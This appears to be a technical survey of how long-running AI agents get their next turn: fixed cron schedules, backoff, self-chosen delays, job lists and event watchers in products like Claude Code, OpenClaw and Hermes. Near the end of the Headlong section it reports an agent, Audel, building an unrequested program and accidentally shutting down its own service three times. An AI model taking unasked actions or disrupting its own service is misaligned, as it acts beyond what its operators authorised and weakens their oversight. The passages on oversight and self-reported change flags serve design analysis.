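# Self-paced and fixed-interval wake-ups in long-running AI agents

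## How an idle agent gets its next turn

A long-running AI agent is software that uses a language model to work on a task for days, weeks or months. It might watch a company's server logs, look after a code project while the owner is away, or follow a market and send a warning when prices move. It spends most of that time waiting, perhaps for a build to finish, a person to reply or the work week to start. A fixed clock can start its next turn, the agent can choose a time before it stops, or a separate program can wake it when a particular event occurs.

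Software companies call these systems "always-on" agents, which is slightly misleading. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building always-on agents* (2026), explains that the name describes only the user's experience. The agent itself "spends most of its time asleep" and wakes now and then to work. Anthropic attributes the recent revival of such agents to models that judge better when to check in with the user, and to falling prices. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. *Long-running agents*, a guide from Cloudflare, which hosts such agents, gives an example of how little they run. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, about 100 of them are running at any moment. The 1% is a round number rather than a measurement, but it correctly shows that an agent is idle most of the time.

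### Why the model cannot start its own turn

A language model takes in text and computes a continuation. Once it has produced the last word, the computation stops, and nothing keeps running in the background to track the time.

The model keeps no record of the exchange either. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which other programs reach Claude as "stateless", so the calling program has to send the whole conversation with every request. The earlier replies in that conversation don't have to come from Claude. A developer can make them up, and the model will continue from them. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation until five minutes after the last request. The caller then doesn't have to resend old text, but the model still can't begin a turn on its own.

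The next request has to come from outside the model. In an ordinary chat a person types it, while in an agent the *harness* sends it. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, runs its tools, keeps its history and starts its turns. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test that takes agents through simulated weeks of real news and market data, defines the harness as the code that, among other jobs, "initiates new turns".

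One turn can involve many calls to the model. The harness sends a prompt, and the model returns a tool call, for example to read a log file. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The harness then has nothing left to run, so the agent is idle.

A *session* is one continuous transcript of messages and tool calls that the model can read back. A *wake-up* is the moment an idle agent gets a new turn, and a *run* is the stretch of work between a wake-up and the next idle period. Suppose an agent looks after a website. At nine o'clock the harness adds the line "check the site" to the transcript and sends the transcript to the model. The model requests the error logs, finds a broken link, repairs it and reports back. By four minutes past nine the run is over. If the site goes down at five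 past, the agent doesn't learn of it until its next wake-up. The *detection delay* is the time between an event and the wake-up at which the agent notices it. Jin and colleagues' formal model of the problem also assumes that the world changes on its own clock "whether or not the agent is watching".

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the session is an append-only log stored outside the harness. If a harness crashes, a replacement looks up the session by its identifier, reads the log and resumes from the last event. While idle, an agent of this kind consists of a stored record and some way of reading it again. Cloudflare describes its own version as something that "exists continuously but runs intermittently".

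### Who can hold the clock

Current software has five main ways to give an idle agent its next turn, listed here from the one that gives the agent the least influence over its timing to the one that can give it the most.

1. A fixed clock sends the agent a prompt at set times, whatever progress it has made. A night guard who walks the building every hour on the hour works this way. The name for this is *fixed-interval re-prompting*, and many products write the schedule in *cron*, the standard Unix notation for recurring times.
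2. A *backoff* rule in the harness lengthens the gap while nothing changes and shortens it when something does. Dentists work like this when they see a patient with sound teeth once a year and one with a new cavity after three months. What the agent finds affects the gap, but the agent doesn't choose it.
3. The agent names one delay before it goes idle, as a cook looks into the oven and sets the timer for ten more minutes. This is the simplest form of *self-pacing*.
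4. The agent keeps its own list of scheduled jobs, some recurring and some not, and can add, move or delete them. People do this with a calendar.
5. A program watches for a stated change and wakes the agent when it detects one, which makes this a *condition wait*. The cook's equivalent is a meat thermometer that beeps at 60 degrees.

Real products can combine features of these methods. One of Cloudflare's code examples checks on a video that another company's servers are producing. It waits a minute before the first check, then adds a minute to each later wait, up to ten minutes. This is only half of a backoff rule, since the wait never gets shorter again. The checks are also plain code with no language model, so the example is close to a condition wait as well.

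Where the condition wait ranks in this order depends on who writes the condition. In one set-up that Jin and colleagues tested, the agent writes the Python program that watches for the condition, so it decides what is worth waking up for. This gives it more control than choosing a wake-up time. If a developer writes the condition, the agent has no more control than it has under a fixed clock.

A self-pacing agent also relies on the harness to wake it. The agent requests a delay of, say, 600 seconds, and the harness sets a timer. The harness can also reject the requested delay. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Claude can pick a delay of one minute to one hour. An agent that decides a task can wait until tomorrow therefore can't schedule that delay with this tool alone.

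Jin and colleagues compare three wake-up mechanisms: a single delay, an editable job list, and a watcher program. An agent can use any of them to wake at any moment, so the richer tools don't give it more choice about when to wake. The best mechanism still varied with the task, and sometimes with the model, so the differences must come from how models use the tools.

### Where the timer lives and what it wakes

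A designer has to decide three things: who picks the wake-up time, whether the timer runs inside or outside the agent's session, and whether the wake-up continues the old session or starts a new one. People often argue about the first when their real complaint is about one of the others.

A good example of the mix-up is *Day 23｜排程與看門狗* (sepher, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese programmers' site about trying Claude Code's self-paced loop and giving up on it. The loop's next wake-up belongs to the session it is supposed to revive, so if the session hangs, crashes or is closed, the wake-up disappears too, and nobody notices that the agent has failed to wake. sepher compares this to an alarm clock locked in the room with the sleeper, and concludes that an agent must never do its own scheduling.

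Anthropic's documentation confirms that a self-paced loop in a background session stops if a wake-up comes due while the session's process isn't running. But sepher's conclusion is too broad. The post shows that the timer should be kept outside the session, and an agent can still choose a time for an outside system to store. Cloudflare rightly distinguishes timers by where they are stored. A timer in the program's working memory is lost when the platform unloads the agent, while a schedule in the agent's database survives and triggers the next wake-up, regardless of who picked the time. The post's other objection, that one hour is too short a maximum, concerns a setting in one product. Also, sepher's experience with outside schedules is limited. Of 806 logged runs of the replacement, which starts a new process for each run, a schedule triggered 34, and the rest were started by hand.

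An agent that wakes on a clock can either continue its old session or start a new one. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes both options in the company's agent, Hermes. A *heartbeat* (a recurring wake-up prompt) arrives in the existing conversation, with all its context, once the session is idle and the interval has passed. The cron feature starts "a fresh isolated session" each time. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also offers both. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, a "thread automation" returns to one conversation on a schedule, while a "standalone automation" starts anew at every run. A user can ask Codex to create either kind or to change its timing later, so the agent can help set the schedule in both cases.

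If the old session continues, the agent doesn't have to work out what it was doing, but the transcript grows with every run. A fresh session starts small, but the agent has only the prompt and any saved notes to work from. For long waits, Cloudflare recommends a compromise in which the agent stores a short summary or step-by-step plan before going idle, and the harness builds the next prompt from it. For thread automations, OpenAI advises users to write a prompt that will still make sense on the fiftieth reading, with instructions on what to do at each wake-up, what is worth reporting, and when to stop or ask for help.

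The three decisions combine fairly freely. When a Claude Code user asks for a check every half hour, a person picks the time, the timer runs inside the session, and each firing continues that session. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduces scheduled deployments, where a person also picks the time, but the timer runs outside the session and each firing starts a new one. Both use fixed schedules, but they will fail in quite different ways.

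### The same choice in control engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in machines that have to keep a temperature, a speed or the level in a tank steady. The 2012 tutorial *An introduction to event-triggered and self-triggered control*, by Heemels, Johansson and Tabuada, distinguishes three ways to time the corrections. A periodic controller measures and corrects at fixed intervals. An event-triggered controller measures constantly and corrects only when the measurement drifts past a set limit. A self-triggered controller uses its latest measurement and a mathematical model of the machine to calculate when the next correction will be due, and does not measure again until then. These correspond to the fixed clock, the condition wait and the self-paced delay. *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018) describes the trade-off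 between them. Event-triggered control needs constant monitoring and may require a correction at any time. The other two let engineers schedule the work in advance, but they depend on an estimate of how long the machine can safely go without a correction, and cautious estimates lead to more corrections than event-triggered control would have needed. A control engineer can often prove from the equations that a gap is safe, but a language model that writes "sleep for 600 seconds" can base that estimate only on its reading of the transcript.

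For an agent, too, the choice affects more than the number of wake-ups. It affects coherence, meaning whether the agent is still pursuing its original task after weeks of interrupted work. It affects how much work is wasted, because at an *empty wake-up*, when the agent finds nothing to do, the model still has to process the prompt and any history that comes with it. It affects failure detection, because the schedule determines how late the agent learns of trouble in the world, and where the timer is placed can determine whether anybody learns that the agent itself has stopped. It also affects oversight, meaning the chances people have to check and correct the agent. A manager who knows that the agent works at nine each morning can be there to read what it did, but an agent that picks its own hours, or wakes in response to events, may have finished before anyone looks.

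## Waking an agent on a fixed clock

The simplest way to keep an idle agent working is to send it the same prompt at a fixed interval. Most agent products offer this. They differ mainly in how they handle problems, such as an agent that is still busy at the scheduled time, a computer that was off, or thousands of users choosing the same time.

### A loop in Claude Code

A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review and automatic tests check. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide to repeating agent work, gives a command for looking after one: "/loop 5m check my PR, address review comments, and fix failing CI". The "5m" is the interval, and everything after it is the prompt.

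Claude first turns the interval into a cron expression, which has five fields, for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and weekday. An interval of ten minutes becomes `*/10 * * * *`, which matches every minute divisible by ten. Some intervals don't fit this notation. Cron has no field for seconds, so Claude Code rounds 30 seconds up to a minute. An interval of seven minutes would be uneven, because `*/7` matches minutes 0, 7, 14 and so on up to 56, and then minute 0 four minutes later. In such cases Claude uses the nearest interval that fits and tells the user which one it picked.

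A scheduler inside Claude Code checks every second whether a job is due. If one is, the scheduler queues the job's prompt at low priority. Claude receives the prompt as a new turn in the same session, either right away if it is idle or after it finishes its current turn.

If Claude spends 25 minutes on a test failure while a job comes due every five minutes, the job "fires once when Claude becomes idle, not once per missed interval", according to Anthropic. This makes sense because a second run would only repeat the check Claude had just made. A late run doesn't delay the later ones, because cron follows the wall clock. If a job scheduled every ten minutes is due at 9:10 but has to wait until 9:19, it is due again at 9:20.

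If the user ends the session in the evening and resumes it the next morning, Claude Code restores the recurring job but doesn't run it for the times it missed overnight. The next run is the first one due after the session resumes. By contrast, an agent that missed runs because it was busy gets one run to cover all of them.

### Why the prompt arrives late on purpose

Claude Code also deliberately delays most recurring jobs so that fewer sessions call Anthropic's servers at the same moment. Programmers call this kind of delay jitter. The delay can be up to half the job's interval, with a maximum of 30 minutes. A job that runs every ten minutes can start up to five minutes late, and an hourly job can start up to 30 minutes late.

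For evenly spaced jobs the delay is the same every time, so the runs stay as far apart as the user asked. In Anthropic's example, a job set for 7 and 37 minutes past each hour is delayed by 14 minutes and runs at 21 and 51 minutes past. The delay hardly matters to someone watching a website, but it matters a lot to someone who wants a summary every morning just before a 9:15 meeting. Choosing a different minute doesn't help, because Claude Code adds a delay there too.

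One-time reminders run on time unless the user sets them for the hour or half hour, when they can run up to 90 seconds early. Jobs that run every five minutes aren't delayed either. Claude Code starts them 15 seconds sooner so that the provider's five-minute cache of the session doesn't expire just before each run.

### What a fixed interval guarantees

The main advantage of a fixed clock is that it limits the agent's idle time to one interval, as long as the harness is running and no other rule holds the prompt back. If a website fails at a random moment while the agent is idle, an agent on a 30-minute clock will check it 15 minutes later on average and 30 minutes later at worst. This limit doesn't depend on the model's judgment, because the harness will wake the model again even if it wrongly concludes that everything is fine.

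The weakness of a fixed clock is that it wakes the agent whether or not anything has changed. It keeps waking the agent even after a colleague has merged the pull request and the job is finished, and the model has to run each time to check for changes. Anthropic's guide advises users to match the interval to how often the thing they are watching changes. This works when the rate is steady, but a pull request might get six comments in an hour and then none for two days, and no single interval suits both periods.

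Developers therefore add rules for what the agent should do when it finds nothing, or rules that stop the clock at times when a run would be pointless.

### OpenClaw's half-hourly check

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. In the summer of 2026, its recurring wake-up was still a separate feature called the heartbeat, which ran every 30 minutes by default and had its own settings and checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md. The developers have since merged the heartbeat into OpenClaw's general scheduler. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that an upgrade tool converts each heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job. The tool can also import the checklist into the job's "scratch", a private note that goes into the prompt and that the agent can edit during a run. The scheduler no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md, so instructions that rely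 on that file are out of date.

A new OpenClaw installation gets one job of this kind, the "Proactive check". It normally runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation, once the agent is idle, and sends its findings to the owner as a direct message. If the agent has nothing to report, it answers NO_REPLY and OpenClaw sends no message.

This reply saves the owner an interruption but not the cost of the run. To save that cost, OpenClaw has a separate rule that skips the run without calling the model when the checklist exists but is empty, though the run still goes ahead when there is no checklist.

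The merger also removed the old heartbeat's suppression of duplicate messages, so the new jobs can send the same update repeatedly. An agent that checks every half hour and finds the same full disk each time could send 48 warnings a day. The prompt now has to prevent this, and OpenClaw's sample prompt tells the agent to report only changes that need attention. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* adds that the prompt should name the sources or checklist to look at, and that the agent shouldn't infer old tasks from past chats. This seems especially important for a job in the main conversation, where the agent can see months-old requests that the owner has forgotten.

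An owner can also set active hours, for example from 08:00 to 22:00. OpenClaw skips recurring runs that fall outside this window but holds one-time jobs until it opens. With recurring runs on the hour and half hour, the last one of the day is at 21:30 and the next at 08:00, so the longest idle period grows from half an hour to ten and a half hours. A gap that long is fine for calendar checks but risky for server monitoring, because a server can fail at any hour.

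Waiting for the agent to be idle can also delay a check. OpenClaw's idle-only setting applies to the whole agent, including its other conversations and jobs, and on a busy agent that several people share, the check "may defer indefinitely". Meanwhile, the agent's other work may have nothing to do with the server it was supposed to check. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler retries a postponed job after 30 seconds and doubles the wait after each failed attempt, up to five minutes. After five postponements, the job list shows a warning.

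Jobs with their own sessions can run at the same time. OpenClaw runs up to eight jobs at once, or up to 16 if the machine has enough free memory, and by default it ends a detached agent run after 60 minutes. If the machine sleeps through several scheduled times, the scheduler merges them. After a restart, it gives overdue agent jobs new times instead of starting them all immediately. If the restart cut off a scheduled agent run before it delivered anything, OpenClaw tries the run once more and asks the agent to start by working out what it had already done. The agent may still repeat an action, such as sending the same email twice.

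The user also chooses whether a job continues the main session or runs in a new, isolated one each time. The main session suits a request like "keep an eye on what we just discussed", while an isolated one suits a nightly report. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* explains that the agent in an isolated job is warned that nobody is there to answer questions or approve anything, so its last message has to be the result, not a plan. If the agent still replies with something like "on it", OpenClaw prompts it once more for the result.

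There are two compromises between these. A job can run separately but read the end of the conversation in which the user created it, and post its result there. Or it can keep its own named session across runs, so that a daily team summary, for example, can build on the previous ones.

### Hermes and the problem of missed runs

Hermes, the Nous Research agent with both a heartbeat and a cron feature, handles late runs differently in each. The heartbeat merges missed runs into one turn, as Claude Code does for a busy agent, and lets any waiting user message go first. But its timer restarts each time it fires, so if a ten-minute heartbeat fires nine minutes late, the next one is due ten minutes after that. This avoids two checks in quick succession, though the heartbeat drifts from the times the user intended.

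The heartbeat prompt also tells the agent to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. Nous Research calls this a "don't-invent-work guard". Without it, a model that receives an instruction every ten minutes can easily treat each one as a request to produce something. In the company's example, the agent sees that 14 of 37 automated tests have finished and replies that it has nothing to report yet.

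Hermes's cron feature checks for due jobs every 60 seconds, holding a lock so that two checks don't overlap. Most of its rules deal with crashes. Hermes moves a job's next run time forward before starting the job. If it waited until the job finished, a crash partway through would leave the job due, and every restart would start it again. But a crash just after the time is changed could lose the run, so Hermes also records the run as pending and restores it once if the process that was going to start it has died. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* summarizes the policy as at most one run for each scheduled time, with a logged reason for every run that Hermes skips.

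Hermes still runs a late job normally if it is within its grace period, which is half the job's interval, but never less than two minutes or more than two hours. A half-hourly job therefore has 15 minutes. Beyond that, Hermes combines all the missed runs into a single catch-up run, unless the operator has turned catch-up off. For example, an hourly job on a computer that was off all weekend will run once on Monday morning instead of more than sixty times.

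One run is enough if the job is to check the present state of something, such as whether a server is working. It may not be enough for a job that produces one item per period. Suppose an agent writes a report on each day's sales and the computer is off from Friday evening to Monday. Neither Claude Code nor Hermes will run the job once for each missing day, so the prompt has to tell the agent to find the last report and fill in the days since. This is probably a good instruction for any scheduled job of this type.

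### Schedules in the cloud

Loops in a Claude Code session, and the usual set-ups of OpenClaw and Hermes, stop when the user's machine is off. Cloud schedules avoid this. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved Claude Code jobs that run on the company's servers, so they continue when the user's laptop is closed. But cloud jobs can't reach files on the user's computer, as Anthropic notes in a comparison of its scheduling options.

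Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, also runs its schedules in the cloud. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* gives the example of a compliance scan every Friday at 8 p.m. New York time. The service also adds jitter of up to 15% of the interval, with a minimum of five seconds and a maximum of nine minutes, which is much less than Claude Code adds. OpenClaw staggers only cron jobs that recur at the top of every hour, and the user can turn this off. Under the default rules, the longest deliberate delays for three common schedules are as follows.

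| Schedule | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 5 minutes | none | 90 seconds |
| Every hour, on the hour | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Every day at 9:00 | 30 minutes | none | 9 minutes |

A cloud schedule can still miss a run. If the customer pauses a Managed Agents schedule, the service doesn't make up the missed runs afterwards. It may also refuse to start a session because the customer has reached a rate limit, a cap on requests within a certain period. The service then records the failed attempt and the reason for it, and waits for the next scheduled time. That matters little for an hourly job, but it would delay the Friday compliance scan by a week, even if the limit lifted within minutes. To avoid that delay, the customer can check the record and start the scan by hand.

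Chronos, the scheduler in Nous Research's hosted option, sets one outside timer for each job's next run and then lets the agent's whole process shut down. When the timer goes off, a web request restarts the process. The job keeps its fixed schedule, but no program has to keep running to check the time every minute.

ChatGPT's version is for ordinary users and runs less often. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, recurring tasks run at most once an hour on paid plans and once a day on the free plan, where the user picks a loose period such as "morning" instead of an exact time. One type, the monitoring task, stops when it meets a stated condition, so it doesn't keep running after the job is finished. For example, if a user writes "Let me know when my package is delivered", ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of the user's Gmail that ends once the package is delivered. Each check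 can use information from earlier runs. A task also pauses if it needs approval for an action, and it doesn't check again until the user responds.

### No gap at all

The interval can also be zero, meaning the harness prompts the agent again as soon as it stops. Claude Code does this with its `/goal` command. The user states a condition, such as "all tests pass", and Claude starts working. At the end of each turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation to a smaller, faster model, which decides whether Claude has met the condition, hasn't met it yet, or can never meet it. If Claude hasn't met it yet, the harness immediately starts another turn and gives Claude the smaller model's reason as guidance.

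Unlike a plain clock, this checks whether the job is finished, and it uses a smaller model for the check instead of the one that did the work. But the smaller model can't run commands or open files. It judges only what is in the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to pick a condition that Claude's own output can demonstrate and to state how Claude should prove it.

Immediate re-prompting works well when the agent can always take another step, but badly when it has to wait, because the agent finds the same unfinished build on each new turn. To handle this, Anthropic's harness stops the loop and returns control to the user if Claude goes several turns in a row without using a tool. If a background command is still running when a turn ends, the harness skips the test and normally waits for the command to finish before prompting Claude again. If the command takes more than 30 minutes, the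 harness prompts Claude to check whether it is stuck, then does so again an hour later and every two hours after that. In an idle session, it does this at most three times before a person has to write something. Even a harness designed to leave no gaps between turns therefore needs a timer when the work depends on something outside the agent.

Headlong, an open-source harness from the Laude Institute and MIT, goes further by dropping the stated goal. Laude's *Headlong* (2026) presents it as an agent that is "never asleep". The harness repeatedly instructs the model to choose its next thought in light of its previous ones, and a message from a person is one more item in the same stream.

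In practice, the agent pauses between runs. Each run schedules the next wake-up, and while nobody is talking to the agent, the gap doubles from 5 seconds to 10, then 20, up to a cap that the user can set. A new message removes the gap. Headlong's timing is therefore a backoff rule with very short initial waits. Its prompt sets it apart, because the agent is supposed to find its own work, which is nearly the opposite of the guard in Hermes.

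On August 5, 2026, Laude's own agent, Audel, built a small program that nobody had asked for, to bring relevant memories back into its thoughts. Late that evening, with nobody talking to it, Audel went back to check whether the program was connected. The program had started at every thought but found nothing, because it was looking for its input in the wrong place. Audel found the fault, repaired it and tested the repair within 48 minutes, and Laude added the corrected program to Headlong. An agent with a fixed checklist would have missed the fault unless someone had put that check on the list.

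Audel's background thinking costs $1 to $2 an hour even with the slowdown, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. It is hard to tell whether this is worth the money, since Laude evaluates changes to the agent mostly by impression and is asking for ideas on how to measure their long-term value. Constant activity also didn't prevent Audel from accidentally shutting down its own service three times, and each time it stayed off because nothing was in place to restart it.

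## Letting the agent set its next wake-up

If a user leaves the interval out of Claude Code's loop command, Claude decides after each run how long to wait before the next one. Anthropic says Claude waits briefly while a build is finishing or a pull request is active and longer when nothing is pending, whereas a fixed interval stays the same in both cases.

### Claude Code's self-paced loop

The loop has four steps.

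1. The harness sends Claude the loop's prompt, and Claude does the work.
2. Before it finishes, Claude calls a tool named ScheduleWakeup. The call contains a delay in seconds, a one-sentence reason for that delay, the prompt for the next run, and a flag for whether anything has changed.
3. The harness raises a delay of less than 60 seconds to 60 and cuts a delay of more than 3,600 seconds to 3,600. It shows the user the delay and the reason, and sets a timer.
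4. When the time is up, the harness sends the prompt from the call as a new turn in the same session, and the loop starts again.

Claude can end the loop by calling the same tool with "stop" set to true, which cancels the pending wake-up immediately. If Claude finishes a run without scheduling a wake-up or stopping the loop, the harness schedules one fallback wake-up for about 20 minutes later. If Claude doesn't schedule anything in that run either, the loop ends.

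The fallback is necessary because each run has to schedule the next one. Without it, a single omitted call would end the loop, perhaps in the middle of a job that the user expected to run all night. The fallback means that one omission only delays the work by about 20 minutes, but two in a row still end the loop, whether or not the work is finished. Fixed-interval wake-ups don't have this problem because they don't depend on the agent to schedule them.

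The one-hour maximum in step 3 can cause unnecessary wake-ups. If Claude sees at midnight that nothing can happen before eight in the morning and asks for eight hours, it gets one hour. It then has to wake up and ask again every hour, so the night takes eight wake-ups instead of one. But the maximum also protects the user when Claude picks too long a delay, because that mistake can't make the next check more than an hour late while the loop is running.

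The user can cancel the pending wake-up, which appears in the session's task list as a one-time job, or stop the loop by pressing Escape while Claude is waiting. The loop also expires after seven days, as Claude Code's fixed-interval jobs do, so that a forgotten loop can't run forever. In seven days a loop can wake 168 times at the longest delay and up to about 10,000 times at the shortest, so the expiry date alone is a poor guide to how much work it will do. A user who closes the session and resumes it later has to start the loop again, whereas Claude Code restores fixed-interval jobs.

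If a user leaves out both the interval and the prompt, Claude works from a built-in maintenance prompt. It continues any unfinished work from the conversation, then maintains the current pull request, and if nothing else is pending, it looks for bugs or simplifies code. Anthropic limits this work to the existing project, and Claude may push or delete something only to continue what the conversation has already authorized. The clean-up work may affect when Claude next wakes up, since an agent that can always look for another bug will seldom have nothing to do.

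Users can replace the maintenance prompt with their own instructions in a file called loop.md. Edits to the file apply from the next run, so they can redirect a loop without stopping it.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about choosing a delay

The main guidance on timing is in the description of the ScheduleWakeup tool, which the harness sends to the model with its other tool descriptions. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) reproduce the text from a version of Claude Code they studied in October 2026. The guidance is unusually specific and depends on what Claude is waiting for.

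| What Claude is waiting for | Advised delay |
|---|---|
| Background work that Claude started and the harness is tracking | 20 minutes or more, as a fallback |
| An outside process that needs close watching, such as a test run on another company's servers | 1 to 4½ minutes |
| Something that takes minutes to change, so that an earlier check would be pointless | 5 minutes to 1 hour, but not exactly 5 minutes |
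| Nothing in particular | 20 to 30 minutes |

When Claude runs a long background command, such as a set of tests, it sets a long delay because the harness gives it a new turn when the command exits. Checking every minute in the meantime would be a waste. The timer is a fallback that keeps the loop going if the command hangs or the notification never arrives. The harness can't track a test run on another company's servers this way, so Claude has to check on it at a pace that matches how fast its status changes.

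The odd treatment of five minutes comes from the *prompt cache*, the provider's short-lived store of text it has already processed. In these sessions the cache expires after five minutes, after which rereading the conversation is slower and more expensive. A 300-second delay would therefore mean paying for a full rereading to wait only 30 seconds longer than a 270-second delay. Anthropic tells Claude to think in "cache windows" rather than round-number minutes, and to either drop to 270 seconds or commit to at least 1,200.

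In Anthropic's example, a test run takes about eight minutes, and Claude should sleep twice for about 270 seconds each time rather than eight times for 60 seconds. The two sleeps total about nine minutes, so Claude gets the result about a minute late but wakes up six fewer times. This seems worthwhile for almost any test run.

The advice works less well for a build that takes 12 minutes. Claude can request a 720-second sleep, which would fit the build best. But a model that plans around cache windows will probably choose either three sleeps of 270 seconds, with two unnecessary wake-ups, or one of 20 minutes, which would end eight minutes after the build does. The agent's choice therefore reflects the provider's caching rules as well as the state of the work. It also depends on how well the model estimates how long a task will take.

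The harness enforces the limits of 60 and 3,600 seconds, but the rest of this guidance is only advice. Nothing in the tool's definition prevents Claude from choosing 300 seconds or checking its own background work every minute. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, found the same division when they read the source code of twelve open-source AI companions, assistants and components for them. In these projects, whether a limit on the agent holds depends on whether it is in the code or only in a prompt.

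The remaining fields of the call mostly help the user. Anthropic asks Claude to give a specific reason, such as "watching CI run" rather than "waiting", because users read it to find out what Claude is doing without having to predict when it will wake. The flag marks runs in which nothing changed. The harness collapses consecutive flagged runs into one streak on the screen, so after a quiet night the user doesn't have to scroll past twenty reports that the build is still waiting. However, Claude fills in both fields itself, so a run in which it overlooked a failure would also be flagged as unchanged.

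The prompt field also accepts any text, although Anthropic tells Claude to copy the loop's original prompt word for word each time. A model that paraphrased the prompt would change its own instructions a little with each run. This is less of a risk in loops that use the maintenance prompt, because Claude passes a fixed placeholder and the harness fills in the instructions when the timer goes off.

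### The backoff rule that Hermes calls self-paced

Hermes has a loop command modelled on Claude Code's, and a user who leaves out the interval gets a mode that is also called "self-paced". In Hermes, though, a backoff rule sets the delay instead of the model. According to Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)*, the first run starts right away and the next one follows a minute later. While the agent's replies stay the same, the gap grows to 2, 4, 8 and then 15 minutes, which is the maximum. When a reply differs from the previous one, the gap returns to one minute.

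The harness compares replies by computing a digest of each one, a short code that depends on the exact text. It does this on the user's side without calling a model, so the comparison adds nothing to the bill. The model has no field for setting a delay. The only decision it can make about future wake-ups is to end the loop, by writing LOOP_COMPLETE on its own line at the end of a reply.

Suppose both agents are watching a database migration that will take an hour, and the log includes that estimate. The backoff rule in Hermes can't use the estimate. If the replies stay the same, it wakes the agent at the start and then after 1, 3, 7, 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes, which makes eight runs. An agent that can set its own delay could read the estimate and sleep for the whole hour. The early checks are useful only if something goes wrong. If the migration fails after five minutes, the agent in Hermes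 can discover this two minutes later, while the agent that relied on the log sleeps for another 55.

A bigger problem is that the rule responds to any change in the reply, even when nothing the user cares about has changed. An agent might write "The build is still running" at one wake-up and "Still waiting for the build" at the next. Nothing has happened, but the text is different, so Hermes goes back to checking every minute. Language models often vary their wording like this, and a single new word resets the gap.

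The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a user asks for a warning when a disk is 90% full. The agent finds the disk 60% full, then 75%, then 88%, and each time replies "Disk usage is fine." Because the reply hasn't changed, the gaps between checks get longer just as the disk is about to fill up. An agent that chose its own delay could notice the rise and check sooner, though it might not.

Nous Research avoids one common false alarm by ignoring timestamps, so two replies that differ only in the time of the check count as the same. Depending on what the harness recognizes as a timestamp, this could also hide a real change, such as a delivery moving from 14:00 to 17:00.

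The wording also affects how long a loop lasts. By default, Hermes pauses a loop after 100 runs. These cover about 24 hours if the replies never change, but about an hour and 40 minutes, plus the time the runs take, if the agent rephrases its answer every time. A user who wants Hermes to watch something overnight should therefore give the agent an exact sentence to use when nothing has changed, and ask it to include any number that matters. In the disk example, a reply that gave the percentage would have reset the gap each time.

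Claude Code's flag for unchanged runs suggests a better design. A harness could lengthen the gap between wake-ups when the model reports no change and shorten it when the model reports one, though Claude Code doesn't use the flag this way. The model would still have to detect changes, but it wouldn't have to repeat itself word for word when nothing had changed, because the harness wouldn't be comparing text.

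Users of Hermes can also set a maximum number of runs or a stopping condition, which a separate model checks after each run. Hermes agents can still do some scheduling themselves. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes a tool for creating, pausing, editing and removing jobs that run in fresh sessions, outside the loop.

### Keeping a list of jobs

A single delay is enough for an agent that is waiting for one thing, but it becomes awkward when the agent is waiting for several. Amp, a coding agent, lets its agents set their own schedules, and Amp's *Right on Schedule* describes two requests that show the difficulty. In one, the user wants the agent to merge a change now and send a reminder in two days to clean up after it. In the other, the agent has to check a long-running job every ten minutes.

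An agent with only one timer could handle both tasks by always setting it for whichever was due first. At each wake-up, it would have to work out from its history which task was due and what else it still had to do. Under Claude Code's one-hour limit, the two-day reminder alone would take 48 wake-ups. An agent with a job list makes two entries and doesn't have to keep track of either task until it is due. Claude Code also has such a list, outside its self-paced loop. Claude can create, list and delete jobs there, and a session can hold up to 50.

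Longer delays solve part of the problem. Speakeasy lets its assistants schedule a single wake-up up to 30 days ahead, with a note to themselves. Dust's agents can set wake-ups for a date or on a recurring schedule. In one example from Dust, an agent asks somebody a question on Slack or Teams and wakes later to look for the answer. A one-hour limit works poorly for this kind of waiting because people may take days to reply.

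#### Springdrift

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that runs one agent continuously and includes a scheduler. The agent can create and change the scheduler's jobs, which can be reminders, to-dos, appointments or recurring tasks. It can use them to plan work sessions, set itself a follow-up, or continue research at regular intervals. When a job is due, the scheduler sends the agent a message with the job's name, its kind and any tags. With a plain delay, the agent learns only that it is time to look again.

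At the start of every cycle, Springdrift's harness also adds the current time, the pending jobs and any overdue jobs to the prompt. In most systems the agent would have to call a tool to see this, and an agent that doesn't know a job is overdue has no particular reason to do so. Brady points out that each check uses resources, and that the agent can't know beforehand whether it will be worth it.

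In Springdrift, a job that the agent schedules reaches it later as an instruction. Because that instruction may be unsafe, messages from the scheduler go through a fuller set of safety checks than messages the operator types. The scheduler also skips jobs once the agent has used up an hourly allowance.

There is little evidence of how well the agent used its calendar. Brady ran one copy of Springdrift with one operator for 23 days and picked five episodes to show what the design makes possible, such as the agent diagnosing its own faults and connecting an email with an earlier chat. None of the episodes is about scheduling, so the case for an agent-run calendar in Springdrift rests mostly on reasoning about the design.

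#### Letta Code

Letta Code, an open-source harness for agents with long-term memory, has both timed follow-ups and a full job list. Version 0.33.1 added a "Wake tool for timed follow-ups", according to Letta's *Changelog*. Feng and colleagues found in the source code that this tool stores a prompt for a later turn. This lets the agent write down what it should do next time, while Claude Code's loop is designed to repeat one prompt.

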